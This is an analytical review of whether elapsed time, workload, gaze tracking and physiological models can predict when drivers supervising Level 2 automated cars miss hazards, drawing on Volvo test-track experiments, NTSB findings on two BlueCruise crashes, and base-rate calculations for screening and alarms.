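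That makes the overall result of Vasta and Biondi's meta-analysis hard to interpret. Across 41 studies with 1,482 participants, they found no significant difference in workload between manual and Level 2 driving, although drivers were more likely to look away and do other things with the system on. Supervising may be about as demanding as driving, or it may be less demanding on an empty road and more demanding in fog, so that the differences cancel out in the average.

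### What a clock can forecast

Elapsed time is the simplest predictor, since every car has a clock. Suppose drivers meet 100 hazards in the first ten minutes of a drive and 100 in the last ten, and detection falls from 85% to 65%, roughly the steepest decline in the fog experiment. They miss 15 hazards early and 35 late. A warning that stayed on for the last ten minutes would cover 35 of the 50 misses, a sensitivity of 70%, but also 65 of the 150 hazards that drivers noticed without help, a false-alarm rate of 43%. If the warning came on at random for half the time, its sensitivity and false-alarm rate would both be about 50%.

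It is also unclear when the warning should start. In the fog, most of the decline came within 20 minutes. Vasta and Biondi list an hour-long simulator experiment in which drivers under Level 2 became slower than manual drivers only after 40 minutes. The timing of the decline probably depends on the road and on how much the driver has to check, so a warning time that suits one drive may be too late on another.

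Time on task also does not account for differences between drivers. Some must tire sooner than others, but people's own reports of how prone they are to fatigue have not predicted who will be most affected under automation.

Workload measures could in principle be more specific to the individual driver, but the differences between automated and manual driving are tiny compared with those between people. In Strayer and colleagues' data, automation slowed the average response by 11 milliseconds, while response times had a standard deviation of about 170 milliseconds. If response times are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen response time from automated driving will be longer than one from manual driving only about 52% of the time. Comparing drivers with their own usual response times should work better, since those are fairly stable. But the car would need a baseline for each driver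 and a way to tell whether a departure from it came from boredom, exhaustion or a difficult junction.

Researchers can currently use elapsed time and workload to predict that a group of drivers will probably monitor less well late in a long, monotonous drive, but not which driver will miss a stopped car or in which minute. To show that these measures can predict individual lapses, researchers would have to record each driver's normal responses over several drives, predict that driver's lapses from later changes in those responses, and check the predictions against staged hazards. Models that track bodily signals in real time attempt something closer to this, and usually also use the driver's behaviour.

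## The view that behaviour reveals a lapse as it develops

On the behavioural view, a warning system does not have to establish why a driver looks away from the road. A camera can record where the driver looks, and a long look away is dangerous whatever the reason. A driver who trusts the car too much, one who is bored and one who can't leave a phone alone may all look away for six seconds at a time.

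Recording behaviour also avoids a problem with self-reports, which may depend on what has just happened to the person. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed test-track experiments in which 76 people supervised a car for half an hour and then had to avoid a stationary object. Twenty-one of them hit it. All 21 were among the 46 drivers who reported high trust that the automation would handle the object, but the drivers rated their trust afterwards, when they already knew whether they had crashed. Even if that knowledge did not affect the ratings, using high trust to predict crashes would have wrongly flagged 25 of the 55 drivers who avoided the object, a false-alarm rate of 45%.

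A record of where people looked during the half hour before avoids this problem because nobody can revise it. Whether it predicts better than the trust ratings depends on how differently good and poor monitors behave and how well a car can measure the difference.

### From camera image to alert

A driver monitoring system usually uses a small camera on the steering column or dashboard, with infrared lamps so that it works in the dark. In each image, software finds the face and marks points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It then fits these points to a three-dimensional model of a head to estimate the *head pose*, the direction the driver's head is facing.

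A system that tracks only head pose will miss a driver who faces forward but looks down at a phone, so many systems also locate the pupils and estimate the direction of gaze. The software then assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the road ahead, a mirror, the centre screen or the driver's lap. Mistakes are most likely near the boundaries between zones. At 70 centimetres from the eyes, an error of five degrees moves the estimated point of gaze by about six centimetres, which may be enough for the software to record a glance at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel as a glance at the road.

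The software then joins the images into a glance history, for example eight seconds on the road, two on the screen and one on the road again, and uses it to estimate how attentive the driver is. The simplest rule is based only on the current glance. Ford's, for example, counts five continuous seconds away from the road as distraction. A driver who looks down for four seconds, up for half a second and down for another four never breaks that rule. A rule that adds up the time off the road over a moving window would detect this pattern. So would a buffer that drains while the driver looks away and refills gradually afterwards, since half a second would restore very little of it.

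Finally, the system issues an alert if the estimate crosses a threshold. In the experiments that Pipkorn and colleagues describe, the first reminder was a message on the instrument display telling the driver to pay attention. Drivers who ignored it got a more insistent one, for example with a sound. A researcher in the back seat did most of what a camera system would do, watching the driver on video, timing each look away and triggering the reminders by hand.

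### Who would crash at the end of the drive

These experiments also provided probably the most direct test of whether behaviour predicts a missed failure. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019) studied 54 of the drivers, looking for signs during the uneventful half hour that would distinguish those who later crashed from the rest.

The car was a Volvo XC90 on a Swedish test track, and a safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation. It followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The researchers had told the drivers to supervise throughout and to expect to deal with hazards such as objects in the lane. At the end of the half-hour drive, the drivers briefly saw an inflatable car or a garbage bag from the top of a rise, about 11 seconds ahead. The lead car then blocked their view of the object until it suddenly changed lanes, leaving them about three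 seconds away from it. The drivers' own car neither braked nor gave any warning.

Everyone encountered the failure at the same point, regardless of where they were looking, so this is a fairer test than a crash investigation can be.

Tivesten and colleagues found that three patterns were associated with crashing: looking at the road too little, keeping the gaze unusually fixed on it, and responding slowly to attention reminders. Volvo's patent application for the method, *System and Method for Detecting and/or Preventing Automation Expectation Mismatch in Vehicle* (2020), gives an example rule for each. It reports the results as proportions, which match the following numbers of drivers.

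| Signal | Warning sign | Crashers flagged (of 21) | Other drivers flagged (of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low attention | For more than 3% of the time, the driver had spent under 1.2 of the previous 4 seconds looking ahead | 12 | 3 |
| Gaze concentration | For more than 38% of the time, the driver had spent over 55 of the previous 60 seconds looking ahead | 5 | 1 |
| Slow response | The driver took more than 0.9 seconds on average to respond to reminders | 7 | 0 |
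| Any of these | | 20 | 4 |

For both gaze signals, a driver has to exceed the limit over the last six minutes and also over the last thirty. The combined rule has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 12%, far better than the trust ratings. (The patent application also gives a "specificity" of 0.967. By its own formula, this is the share of unflagged drivers who did not crash. The rule correctly left alone 88% of the drivers who avoided the object.)

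The main weakness is that these figures come from the same drivers the researchers used to derive the patterns, and the patent application reports no test on anyone else. The rule contains eleven numbers that the researchers could adjust, such as the four-second window and the 0.9-second limit, and they had only 21 crashes to fit them to. The rule would probably be less accurate with new drivers. Even without this problem, 20 out of 21 is compatible with a true sensitivity from 76% to almost 100%, and four out of 33 is compatible with a false-alarm rate from 3% to 28%.

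How many crashers are flagged depends on the exact limits. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 70% of the crashers showed low attention to the road, but the limits in the patent application flag only 57% of them. The sample also seems to include all 21 crashers and only 33 of the 55 other drivers. This need not distort the sensitivity or the false-alarm rate, but it makes the share of alarms that are correct higher than it would be among all 76 drivers.

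The rule also identifies which drivers are likely to lapse, but not when. One of its limits covers the last 30 minutes, which was the entire drive, so the accuracy figures apply to a judgement made just before the object appeared. Tivesten and colleagues say that a car with an eye tracker could run the method in real time. But if the method needed 30 minutes of data, it would not help on shorter trips, and a judgement made after ten minutes may well be less accurate.

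### Comparing the signals

The history of a driver's glances is more useful than the direction of gaze at a single moment. Just before the object came into view, about 30% of the drivers who went on to crash were looking away from the road, compared with about 14% of the others. A car that flagged everyone looking away at that moment would have caught about six of the 21 drivers who crashed, and would also have flagged about eight of the 55 who didn't.

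The low-attention rule depends on both the length and the sequence of looks away from the road. Two two-second looks separated by half a second on the road count towards the limit, although a single 2.5-second look does not. A five-second look adds 3.4 seconds to the total. The limit is 3% of half an hour, or 54 seconds, so a driver exceeds it with 16 five-second looks, or about one every two minutes, provided that at least four come in the last six minutes. These looks last only 80 seconds in total, less than 5% of the half hour, so a system that tracked only total time off the road would probably not react to them.

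The share of time spent looking at the road has another drawback, because both very low and very high values can be warning signs. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, found that drivers crashed even while looking at the object they hit. Suppose that half of the drivers who crash look ahead 60% of the time and the other half 98%, for an average of 79%. If everyone who avoids a crash also looks ahead 79% of the time, the two groups will have the same average even though their behaviour differs.

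A slow response to reminders produced no false alarms in the Volvo data. The signal is appealing because each reminder tests whether the driver is ready to respond. However, it cannot be used to assess a driver who never looks away long enough to receive a reminder. It also measures the response to a message rather than to a hazard, and a driver could learn to look up promptly at each message without watching the road any more closely.

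Many Level 2 systems check for hands on the wheel, which seems a poor substitute for watching the driver's eyes. The experimenters required 30 of the 76 drivers to hold the wheel. Nine of these 30 (30%) crashed, as did 12 of the other 46 (26%). Pipkorn and colleagues compared two groups of 30 drivers and found that those who had to hold the wheel did not steer significantly earlier either. They suggest that holding it might help more when the car suddenly steers the wrong way.

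This experiment tested the effect of requiring drivers to hold the wheel, not whether letting go predicts a lapse. A driver who lets go against instructions may take supervision less seriously, but only two of the 30 drivers had their hands off the wheel just before the object came into view, which is too few to tell.

The evidence on phone handling is weaker still. The Volvo rules do not include it, and Reagan and colleagues recorded it in their month-long trial but staged no failures. A camera that recognises a phone in the driver's hand could help predict where the driver will look in the next few seconds, since someone who glances up halfway through a message will probably look down again. It would not help with a driver who reads the message on the centre screen.

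### Physiological and machine-learning models

Other researchers have tried to estimate the driver's state from bodily signals or ratings, mostly with machine learning. *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues, 2026) classifies drivers' awareness using a wristband. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025) models how trust, perceived risk and workload affect whether drivers have the automation on. *TRUCE-AV* (Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues, 2025) estimates trust from facial expression, gaze and heart rate. *Predicting drivers' takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions* (Liang, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) predicts how quickly drivers respond to a request to take over.

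None of these models predicted a missed failure, and only one study reports how well its model worked on people whose data was not used to train it.

| Study | People | What the model predicted | How the researchers split the data | Same drivers | New drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues | 4 | One of four awareness labels | At random, from overlapping 30-second windows | 93% correct | 45–58% correct |
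| Jeevanandam and Jain | 16 | Self-ratings, and whether the automation was on | First half of each drive for fitting, second half for testing | 36–100% correct on whether it was on (7 people) | Not tested |
| Bhalla and colleagues | 31 | Self-rated trust, from 1 to 10 | Into five parts, each used once for testing | Up to 94% correct | Not reported |
| Liang and colleagues | 57 | Takeover time in seconds | At random, by takeover | 14% of variation explained | Not tested |

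Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues recorded four men driving a Toyota Prius with openpilot on public highways. A co-pilot took each man through 16 situations, some with his eyes off the road or hands off the wheel. A wristband measured heart rate, blood flow, skin temperature, sweating and movement. For a driver it had not been trained on, a model chose the right label about 54% of the time on average. Always choosing that driver's most common label would have been right 31–36% of the time, so only a little of what the model learned carried over. This fits Lohani and colleagues' finding that bodily measures are stable within a person but differ between people.

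The 93% for familiar drivers is probably too high. A new 30-second window started every three seconds, so neighbouring windows shared 27 seconds of data. The researchers assigned windows at random, with 70% going into training. About nine in ten test windows therefore had at least one immediate neighbour, with almost the same data, in the training set. Each man also took part in only one session, so the study cannot show whether the model would still classify his state correctly the next day.

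It is also unclear what the model recognised, because the situations differed in what the driver did with his head and hands, and a movement sensor on the wrist may have picked up some of these differences directly. A personalised model also has the practical problem of needing labelled examples from every driver. In the experiment, the co-pilot created these by arranging the situations. Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues propose starting with a general model and adapting it as data accumulate, but this would still require some way to determine how aware the driver had been.

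Jeevanandam and Jain's model is simple enough to write down. Each second, it updates the driver's trust *T* from its current value and the difficulty of the road *d*, which is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere:

*T*(next) = *a* × *T*(now) + *b* × *d* + *c*

Perceived risk and workload have equations of the same form. The model predicts that the automation will be on if the driver's trust or workload is above a personal threshold, or if perceived risk is below a personal threshold. Each driver has twelve parameters to estimate, and a few minutes of driving can supply enough data.

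The model was less accurate when the researchers tested it on a later part of the drive, which is a stricter test than dividing overlapping windows at random. For the seven people whom it described well, accuracy averaged 88% when the researchers fitted the model to the entire drive, but 71% on the second half when they fitted the model only to the first. High accuracy can also be uninformative. The model scored 100% for two other people who never changed the setting during the period analysed, because it predicted no change.

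A more basic problem is that a driver may turn the automation on and still watch the road closely, so having it on is not a lapse. The simulated car also never failed, so drivers had no failure to miss.

Bhalla and colleagues' 94% result raises the same doubt about overlapping data. Each person gave 17 trust ratings over two simulated rides, and the researchers filled in the values between ratings. They then took ten-second windows starting a tenth of a second apart, so neighbouring windows shared 99% of their data. They did not report keeping all of each person's windows in either the training set or the test set. Their best model combined many decision trees, which can memorise near-duplicates, while simple linear models were right only about 26% of the time. The gap may partly reflect a complicated relationship between faces and trust, but checking this would require a test on new people.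 The rides were also fully automated, so the participants had no duty to monitor anything.

### Why a warning changes the task

Takeover time seems more closely related to safety than a trust rating is, since a driver who takes over too slowly may crash. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, drivers did a memory task in a simulator while a Level 3 car drove. Seven seconds before the car would have reached the scene of a collision, it beeped and displayed a request to take over. The researchers measured how long each driver took to steer or press a pedal. Each driver received nine requests, and the experiment produced 479 usable takeovers.

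In a study by Liang and colleagues, drivers rated how demanding each takeover had been and how capable they had felt. The difference between these ratings is their *spare capacity*, which explained 13% of the variation in takeover time. Thirteen personal characteristics, including age, driving style and trust, explained only 1%. Using spare capacity instead of these characteristics reduced the model's average error from 1.00 to 0.94 seconds. The study also reports a correlation of −0.98 between spare capacity and the average takeover time at each level of spare capacity, but averaging removes most of the differences between individual takeovers, which a car would have to predict.

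Even the 13% overstates how well the ratings could predict drivers' response speed. The drivers gave their ratings after they had taken over, so a car could not have used them in advance. One of the questions was whether they had responded promptly, so part of the relationship is between the drivers' actual speed and their own judgement of it.

A better model of takeover time would still not predict monitoring lapses. A Level 3 takeover request is an unmistakable signal to act. Without such a request, a Level 2 driver has to notice a stopped vehicle, realise that the car will not deal with it, and then act.

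In the Volvo experiments, that realisation seems to have taken up much of the available time. High-trust drivers typically showed surprise about 7.6 seconds before reaching the object and low-trust drivers about 7.3 seconds before, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the high-trust drivers typically began to steer only 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the low-trust drivers. Pipkorn and colleagues expect that a warning would have produced earlier responses. If so, data from warned drivers cannot show who would have waited too long without a warning.

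Such data also leave out drivers who never respond. About half of the drivers who crashed in the Volvo experiments neither steered nor braked, so they have no response time to predict.

A takeover-time model can even rank drivers in the wrong order for Level 2. Suppose that Maria reacts within one second of any alert but often looks away for six seconds, while Tom takes two seconds to react but never looks away for more than two seconds. The model would correctly predict that Maria takes over faster after an alert. But a Level 2 car cannot alert the driver to a hazard it has not detected. If such a hazard leaves five seconds to respond, Maria will miss a third of those that appear while she is looking away for six seconds, and Tom will miss none.

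## Whether eyes on the road show that a driver is monitoring

An eye-tracking camera can give early warning only if drivers who look at the road usually take in what is there and act on it. Victor and colleagues report that the 21 drivers who crashed in the Volvo test-track experiments had looked at the object they hit.

### Hitting an object in plain view

Victor and colleagues ran three experiments with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on driving automation. In the first, 30 people received brief instructions and no reminders to pay attention. Eleven of them looked away for more than eight seconds at a time, one for almost 40 seconds, and one person was asleep when a stationary car appeared ahead. The test car braked by itself in this experiment, so nobody could crash.

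The other 76 drivers received attention reminders and much more information. Sixteen read a two-page manual about the car's limits and their own responsibility. The remaining 60 had half an hour of training, in which they were told that the car did not detect objects on the road and saw a driver dealing with one. The reminders kept drivers looking at the road. Between 10 and 15 seconds before reaching the object, these 76 drivers did so 93% of the time on average, compared with 76% in the first experiment.

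But five of the 16 drivers crashed, as did 16 of the 60. The extra training seems to have made little difference, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Recent experience of a failure did not clearly help the group of 16 either. The car had drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before they met the object, and six of them had not steered it back.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to drivers expecting the car to act. A driver sees the object, assumes that the car will brake or steer round it, and waits until it is too late to avoid a crash. Of the 16 trained drivers who crashed, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One recalled thinking at first that "it might handle this". Some of those who crashed said they had trusted the car because it had kept its lane and its distance so well. This was weak evidence of how it would respond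 to an obstacle, but after half an hour they had little else to judge it by.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests heavily on what people said after they had crashed, when they may have been looking for a reason. Ten of the 21 also reported that they had not noticed the object until the car in front moved aside, although their eyes had been on the path towards it when it first came into view. Expectation may explain why they hesitated in the last three seconds, but it less easily explains why they had not noticed the object earlier. Victor and colleagues say people may have looked without noticing, but think it more likely that drivers were paying attention and predicted wrongly. Knowing how many of the drivers who avoided the object had also missed it at first would help to choose between these explanations.

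The test track may also have contributed to some of the crashes. Two of the five drivers who crashed after reading the manual said they had decided not to intervene, and some said that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. Presumably fewer people would risk hitting a real car.

### Acting late on a hazard

If drivers wait because they expect the car to act, they should stop waiting once they know that it won't. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* by telling 48 drivers in a simulator that the automation could not detect or respond to any hazard. Each person then drove through a town at 30 mph, twice by hand and twice with a hands-off Level 2 system. About once a minute they met a pedestrian walking towards the road or an oncoming car about to turn across their path. In half of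 these encounters the pedestrian or car became a real hazard, and in the other half it stopped in time.

For the real hazards, drivers first looked at the pedestrian or car about equally early with and without automation. But they braked or steered later when the automation was on, by about 0.6 seconds for a pedestrian from the right and about a second (44 feet of travel at 30 mph) for the other two.

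When a pedestrian from the left stopped at the kerb, drivers looked at the pedestrian half a second sooner with automation on, but they were still less likely to brake or steer. A monitoring system that scored drivers by how quickly they looked at hazards would therefore have rated them at least as highly under automation and missed the delay in their response.

Drivers may have responded late because their hands were off the wheel and because the researchers had asked them to keep the automation on as much as possible, which gave them a reason to wait until a pedestrian stepped out. Some of the difference may also come from the measurement, since turning the wheel by more than two degrees counted as a response and people who steer by hand make small corrections anyway. Hazards were far more frequent than on a real road, so these drivers were probably more prepared than most. Even so, there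 was a gap between seeing and acting, although the drivers had no reason to expect help from the car.

Mental load can also affect how drivers respond to a failure. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) found that when automated steering failed without warning, drivers' response times depended on how severe the failure was and how much else they had on their minds. A camera that records only the direction of gaze cannot measure either. Their model predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

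### Looking without noticing

Experimenters can check whether people took in what they looked at by testing their memory afterwards. In an experiment by Strayer and others, drivers talking on a mobile phone looked at roadside billboards as often as other drivers did, but later recognised fewer of them. Failing to notice something clearly visible because attention is elsewhere is usually called *inattentional blindness*.

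In *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024) found that automation had the opposite effect, although a similar one might be expected. In a simulator, 27 people drove for ten minutes by hand and ten minutes with a Level 2 system, passing ten billboards with well-known brand logos on each drive. They then took a surprise test on which logos they had seen.

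| Average per drive | By hand | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the road and mirrors | 65% | 42% |
| Billboards looked at, out of 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Billboards recognised afterwards, out of 10 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Share recognised of the billboards looked at | 51% | about 70% |

With automation on, drivers looked at more billboards, remembered more of what they looked at, and rated the drive as much less demanding. Jalal Eddine and colleagues suggest that drivers turned their spare attention to things unrelated to driving. A camera could easily miss this. According to the NTSB, Ford's system counts a gaze through the windscreen as attention to the road, so it would probably have counted many of the looks at these billboards.

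The figures also show that gaze and noticing are only loosely connected. When driving by hand, people recognised only about half of the billboards they had looked at, or roughly two per drive. But they recognised 4.4 in total, so the eye tracker had recorded no look at more than half of the billboards they recognised. They may have seen these from the corner of the eye, or in looks shorter than the researchers' minimum of 150 milliseconds. Guessing can account for only a few, since people wrongly claimed to have seen 9% of the logos that had not appeared.

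However, the memory test involved billboards rather than hazards, and drivers can forget a logo they saw. A driver might notice a stopped lorry in good time but be unable to say an hour later what was painted on it. The test is better evidence that gaze is an imperfect measure of attention than it is of how often drivers miss hazards.

### When the mind wanders

Drivers can also stop attending to the road without looking away from it. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* distinguishes drivers who lose track of the road because they take up another activity from those whose minds drift unintentionally during monotonous supervision. A driver thinking about a quarrel at work may face the road the entire time.

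Gouraud and colleagues describe people in this state as partly cut off from their surroundings, with little or no reaction to what happens there. They may not know that it is happening. People whose minds wander while they read understand less of the text and react less to difficult passages, although their eyes are presumably still on the page. Gouraud and colleagues describe a theory that a reader or operator who takes in less understands less of what is going on, so the situation holds their attention less well and they take in even less.

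Suppose a driver looks at the road for 90% of a drive but thinks about something else for 30% of that time. For 27% of the drive, then, the camera classifies the driver as attentive when their mind is elsewhere. That is nearly three times as long as the driver spends looking away. The driver might still notice a hazard during that time, since a sudden movement or a brake light may bring their attention back.

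Nobody seems to know how often it would. Much of the evidence comes from studies of reading, laboratory tasks and aviation, and researchers commonly detect mind-wandering by interrupting people to ask about it, which a car could hardly do every few minutes. How mind-wandering relates to complacency is also unclear. Gouraud and colleagues think that trusting a machine may free up an operator's attention, which then drifts, but they say the drifting could equally come first. If trust comes first, a rise in trust might give some warning of mind-wandering, but otherwise boredom would probably be the better sign.

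Gaze may still help show whether a driver is monitoring. Tivesten and colleagues linked an unusually fixed gaze to crashing, and a driver lost in thought might well have such a gaze. But only a few of the drivers who crashed showed it, and it could have other causes.

### San Antonio

The two BlueCruise crashes show what a monitoring system in a production car recorded just before a real failure. In February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E through San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph at night, with the hands-free system on. A driver ahead of him had just changed lanes quickly to avoid a Honda stopped in his lane. The Ford hit the Honda without braking, and the Honda's driver died.

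The Ford driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. The NTSB recovered this record of his gaze over the last five seconds:

| Where he looked | For how long |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

He looked at the road for one second in total, but the monitoring system rated him attentive throughout those five seconds, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert.

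The camera's software apparently classified each of his looks correctly as at the screen or at the road, but the alert rule ignored most of that information. A look at the road of only 0.2 seconds resets Ford's five-second timer. Each of his three looks at the screen was also shorter than the two seconds that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices allow for a single look. This pattern of looks exceeded neither limit, but it left him almost no chance of recognising a stopped car during those five seconds.

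Brief looks at the road can cause a car to wrongly classify a driver as attentive, and they can also give the driver that false impression. Two weeks after the crash, the driver told Ford that he had "definitely" been paying attention to the road. He may have believed it, since he had looked up three times in five seconds.

The record of the last 30 seconds is less complete. At 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact, the car alerted him to look back at the road. Each alert came after he had looked away for at least five seconds, or at least eight if he had been looking at the instrument display. The NTSB adds these two looks to the four seconds at the end and concludes that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

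This total is slightly too high for the last 30 seconds. An alert comes at the end of a long look away, so most of the look that triggered the earlier alert came more than 30 seconds before impact. The record supports at least 10 to 13 seconds of looking away in the last 30. The true figure could be higher, because he may have kept looking away after each alert, and nobody knows where he looked for much of the time between them.

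### The European limits applied to San Antonio

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates new cars for safety, has stricter criteria for its top ratings. As the NTSB summarises them, a car must alert the driver after a look away from the road of more than three seconds, and must detect repeated shorter looks away, including those that total 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds.

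The three-second limit would have made a modest difference, triggering the first alert two seconds sooner for each of the driver's two long looks.

The 10-second limit is more relevant to what the driver did at the end. He had looked away for at least 10 of the last 30 seconds, which reaches the limit even on the strict count. But whether this would have triggered an alert depends on when he last looked at the road for two seconds. The table assumes that long looks away count towards the total along with short ones.

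| Last two-second look at the road | Time away since then | Would the limit have been reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Before both long looks | At least 10 seconds by the second alert | Yes, at least 8 seconds before impact |
| Between the long looks | At least 9 seconds by impact | Possibly, in the last 8 seconds |
| After the second alert | 4 to 5 seconds by impact | No |

He cannot have reset the count in the last five seconds, because none of his looks at the road lasted more than 0.4 seconds. But he could have taken a two-second look in the three seconds between the second alert and the start of the detailed record. The available data do not show whether he did.

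The European rule would have counted his behaviour at the end as accumulating distraction, whereas Ford's rule counted each episode from zero. Even so, the European rule might not have triggered an alert in time. It is also a standard for judging newer cars, and Ford did not have to meet it with a 2022 model.

### Philadelphia

A week later, at 3:16 in the morning, a 23-year-old woman drove another Mach-E into two stopped cars on a motorway in Philadelphia. Two people died. Hands-free BlueCruise was again on, and she was travelling at 72 mph in a work zone with a limit of 45. Shortly before, another driver had swerved round the stopped cars and lost control.

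In this crash, the monitoring system recorded the driver's gaze on the road throughout the last five seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence. An alert rule that added up her glances away from the road would have counted none in those five seconds. The only alert recorded in the last half-minute came 26 seconds before the crash, and the system recorded her eyes on the road three seconds after that alert.

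A single image from the camera, taken two seconds before impact, however, shows her sitting upright with her eyes open and her left hand holding a dark, straight-edged object at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB thinks this was probably a phone. To test how the system would classify this, investigators put a volunteer in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone held there, both upright and sideways. The system consistently classified his gaze as directed at the windscreen. When he looked at a point just below the windscreen, it correctly registered that he was looking away from the road.

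The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so its view doesn't include the space between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. On camera, a driver reading a message on a phone held there looks much like a driver watching traffic. A stricter time limit would not fix this, because the system counts time spent reading as time spent watching the road. Euro NCAP's criteria instead require the car to detect a phone held in certain positions near the top of the wheel.

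But the phone may not fully explain the driver's failure to respond. A hospital test about three and a half hours after the crash measured 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre of her blood serum. A laboratory later found 0.078 in a blood sample, along with the active ingredient of cannabis. The NTSB attributes her failure to respond to a combination of impairment, disengagement from driving and speed. Investigators never obtained the phone. Her call records show no activity in the last nine minutes, but they would not necessarily show whether she was reading something on it.

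The system may have measured her gaze wrongly while she was reading. It may also have measured her gaze correctly while she stared at the road, but wrongly rated her "attentive" when she was too impaired to react, because Ford's camera system is not designed to detect impairment. We can't tell from the record which happened, and both may have been true at different moments in the last five seconds.

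### What forward gaze is worth

Better engineering could fix much of what went wrong in these two cars. In San Antonio, the software already had the information it needed, and a rule covering a longer period would have used it. In Philadelphia, the car needed another way to distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road. Neither change would help with a driver who sees an obstacle and waits for the car to brake, or one who is thinking about something else.

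The last Volvo experiment gives a rough idea of how informative forward gaze is when it is measured well. Victor and colleagues coded gaze by hand from video. By their figures, nine of the 60 trained drivers looked away from the road at some point in the last five seconds, and six of them hit the object. The other 51 kept their eyes on the road, but ten of them, about one in five, also hit it. Looking away was therefore a strong warning sign, but an alarm based on gaze in those five seconds would have missed ten of the 16 crashes.

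A longer record may be better for detecting lapses, even those that don't show in the direction of gaze at the time. Tivesten and colleagues found half-hour patterns that identified many drivers who were looking ahead at the end. If the patterns hold up with new drivers, people who expect the car to handle everything may also watch it a little differently during the rest of the drive.

The experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests a more basic difficulty, which is that Level 2 automation removes some of the evidence that a driver has noticed a hazard. People driving by hand often reacted to a pedestrian before the pedestrian stepped into the road, and a car could in principle take that early reaction as a sign that the driver had noticed. With Level 2 on, drivers mostly left the controls alone until the hazard was real. A driver who has seen the pedestrian and is ready to brake then gives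 the car much the same evidence as one who has noticed nothing, so the camera has to supply the missing evidence.

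## How accurate a predictor must be to screen drivers

A predictor can correlate with poor monitoring and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. These errors are easy to overlook because a correlation describes a whole group. An employer, however, has to judge one applicant at a time, and a car has to predict whether its driver will monitor the road over the next few seconds.

### From a correlation to a rejected applicant

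Suppose 1,000 people apply to supervise automated cars, and the employer gives them the monitoring questions from the revised complacency scale. Merritt and colleagues reported a correlation of magnitude 0.42 between answers to those questions and how people said they would monitor. Assume that the same correlation holds for real monitoring and that both sets of scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The employer rejects the 100 applicants with the most complacent answers.

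If the questionnaire were useless, about 10 of those 100 would be among the 100 worst monitors by chance. With a correlation of 0.42, about 28 would be. The employer would therefore reject about 72 people who are not among the worst monitors and miss about 72 who are.

The top tenth of a bell curve starts 1.28 standard deviations above the mean (the standard deviation measures how spread out scores are). With a correlation of 0.42 between questionnaire scores and poor monitoring, about 2.8% of people are in the top tenth on both, or 28 of the 1,000. The rejected applicants' questionnaire scores average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Their monitoring is only 0.42 times as far from the mean, or about 0.74 standard deviations worse, so most of them aren't in the worst tenth.

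Probably fewer than 28 of the 100 rejections would be correct. The plain correlation in Merritt and colleagues' data was 0.38, which gives 26. They also asked about imagined scenarios, so the correlation with real monitoring may be weaker. If it were half of 0.42, only about 18 of the rejections would be correct.

Brady and colleagues report correlations with performance on actual monitoring tasks, though not in cars. They found too few comparable studies to estimate a correlation for complacency itself. The table applies the same calculation to some of their results.

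| Measure | Correlation with monitoring | Worst monitors among 100 people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing lots | 0 | 10 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.19 | 17 |
| Working memory | 0.31 | 22 |
| Fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) | 0.40 | 27 |
| Monitoring questions, imagined scenarios | 0.42 | 28 |
| Hypothetical better test | 0.74 | 50 |

The correlation would have to be about 0.74 for even half of the rejections to be correct, and none of these measures comes close. The employer could catch more of the worst monitors by rejecting more people. With a correlation of 0.42, rejecting half of all applicants would exclude about 79 of the 100 worst monitors, along with 421 other people.

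### From a detector to an alarm

A camera system that detects lapses has a similar problem. Suppose its software divides a drive into ten-second windows, detects 95% of the windows with a lapse and gives a false alarm in 5% of the others. If lapses occur in 1% of windows, then 10,000 windows include 100 with a lapse and 9,900 without. The software would give 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms would be correct. It would give about 21 alarms an hour, about 18 of them false.

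In general, if *b* is the base rate of lapses, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

*s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The table shows how much this depends on the base rate, with sensitivity fixed at 95%.

| Windows with a lapse | Correct alarms, 5% false-alarm rate | Correct alarms, 0.5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 16% |
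| 1% | 16% | 66% |
| 5% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 68% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% | 98% |

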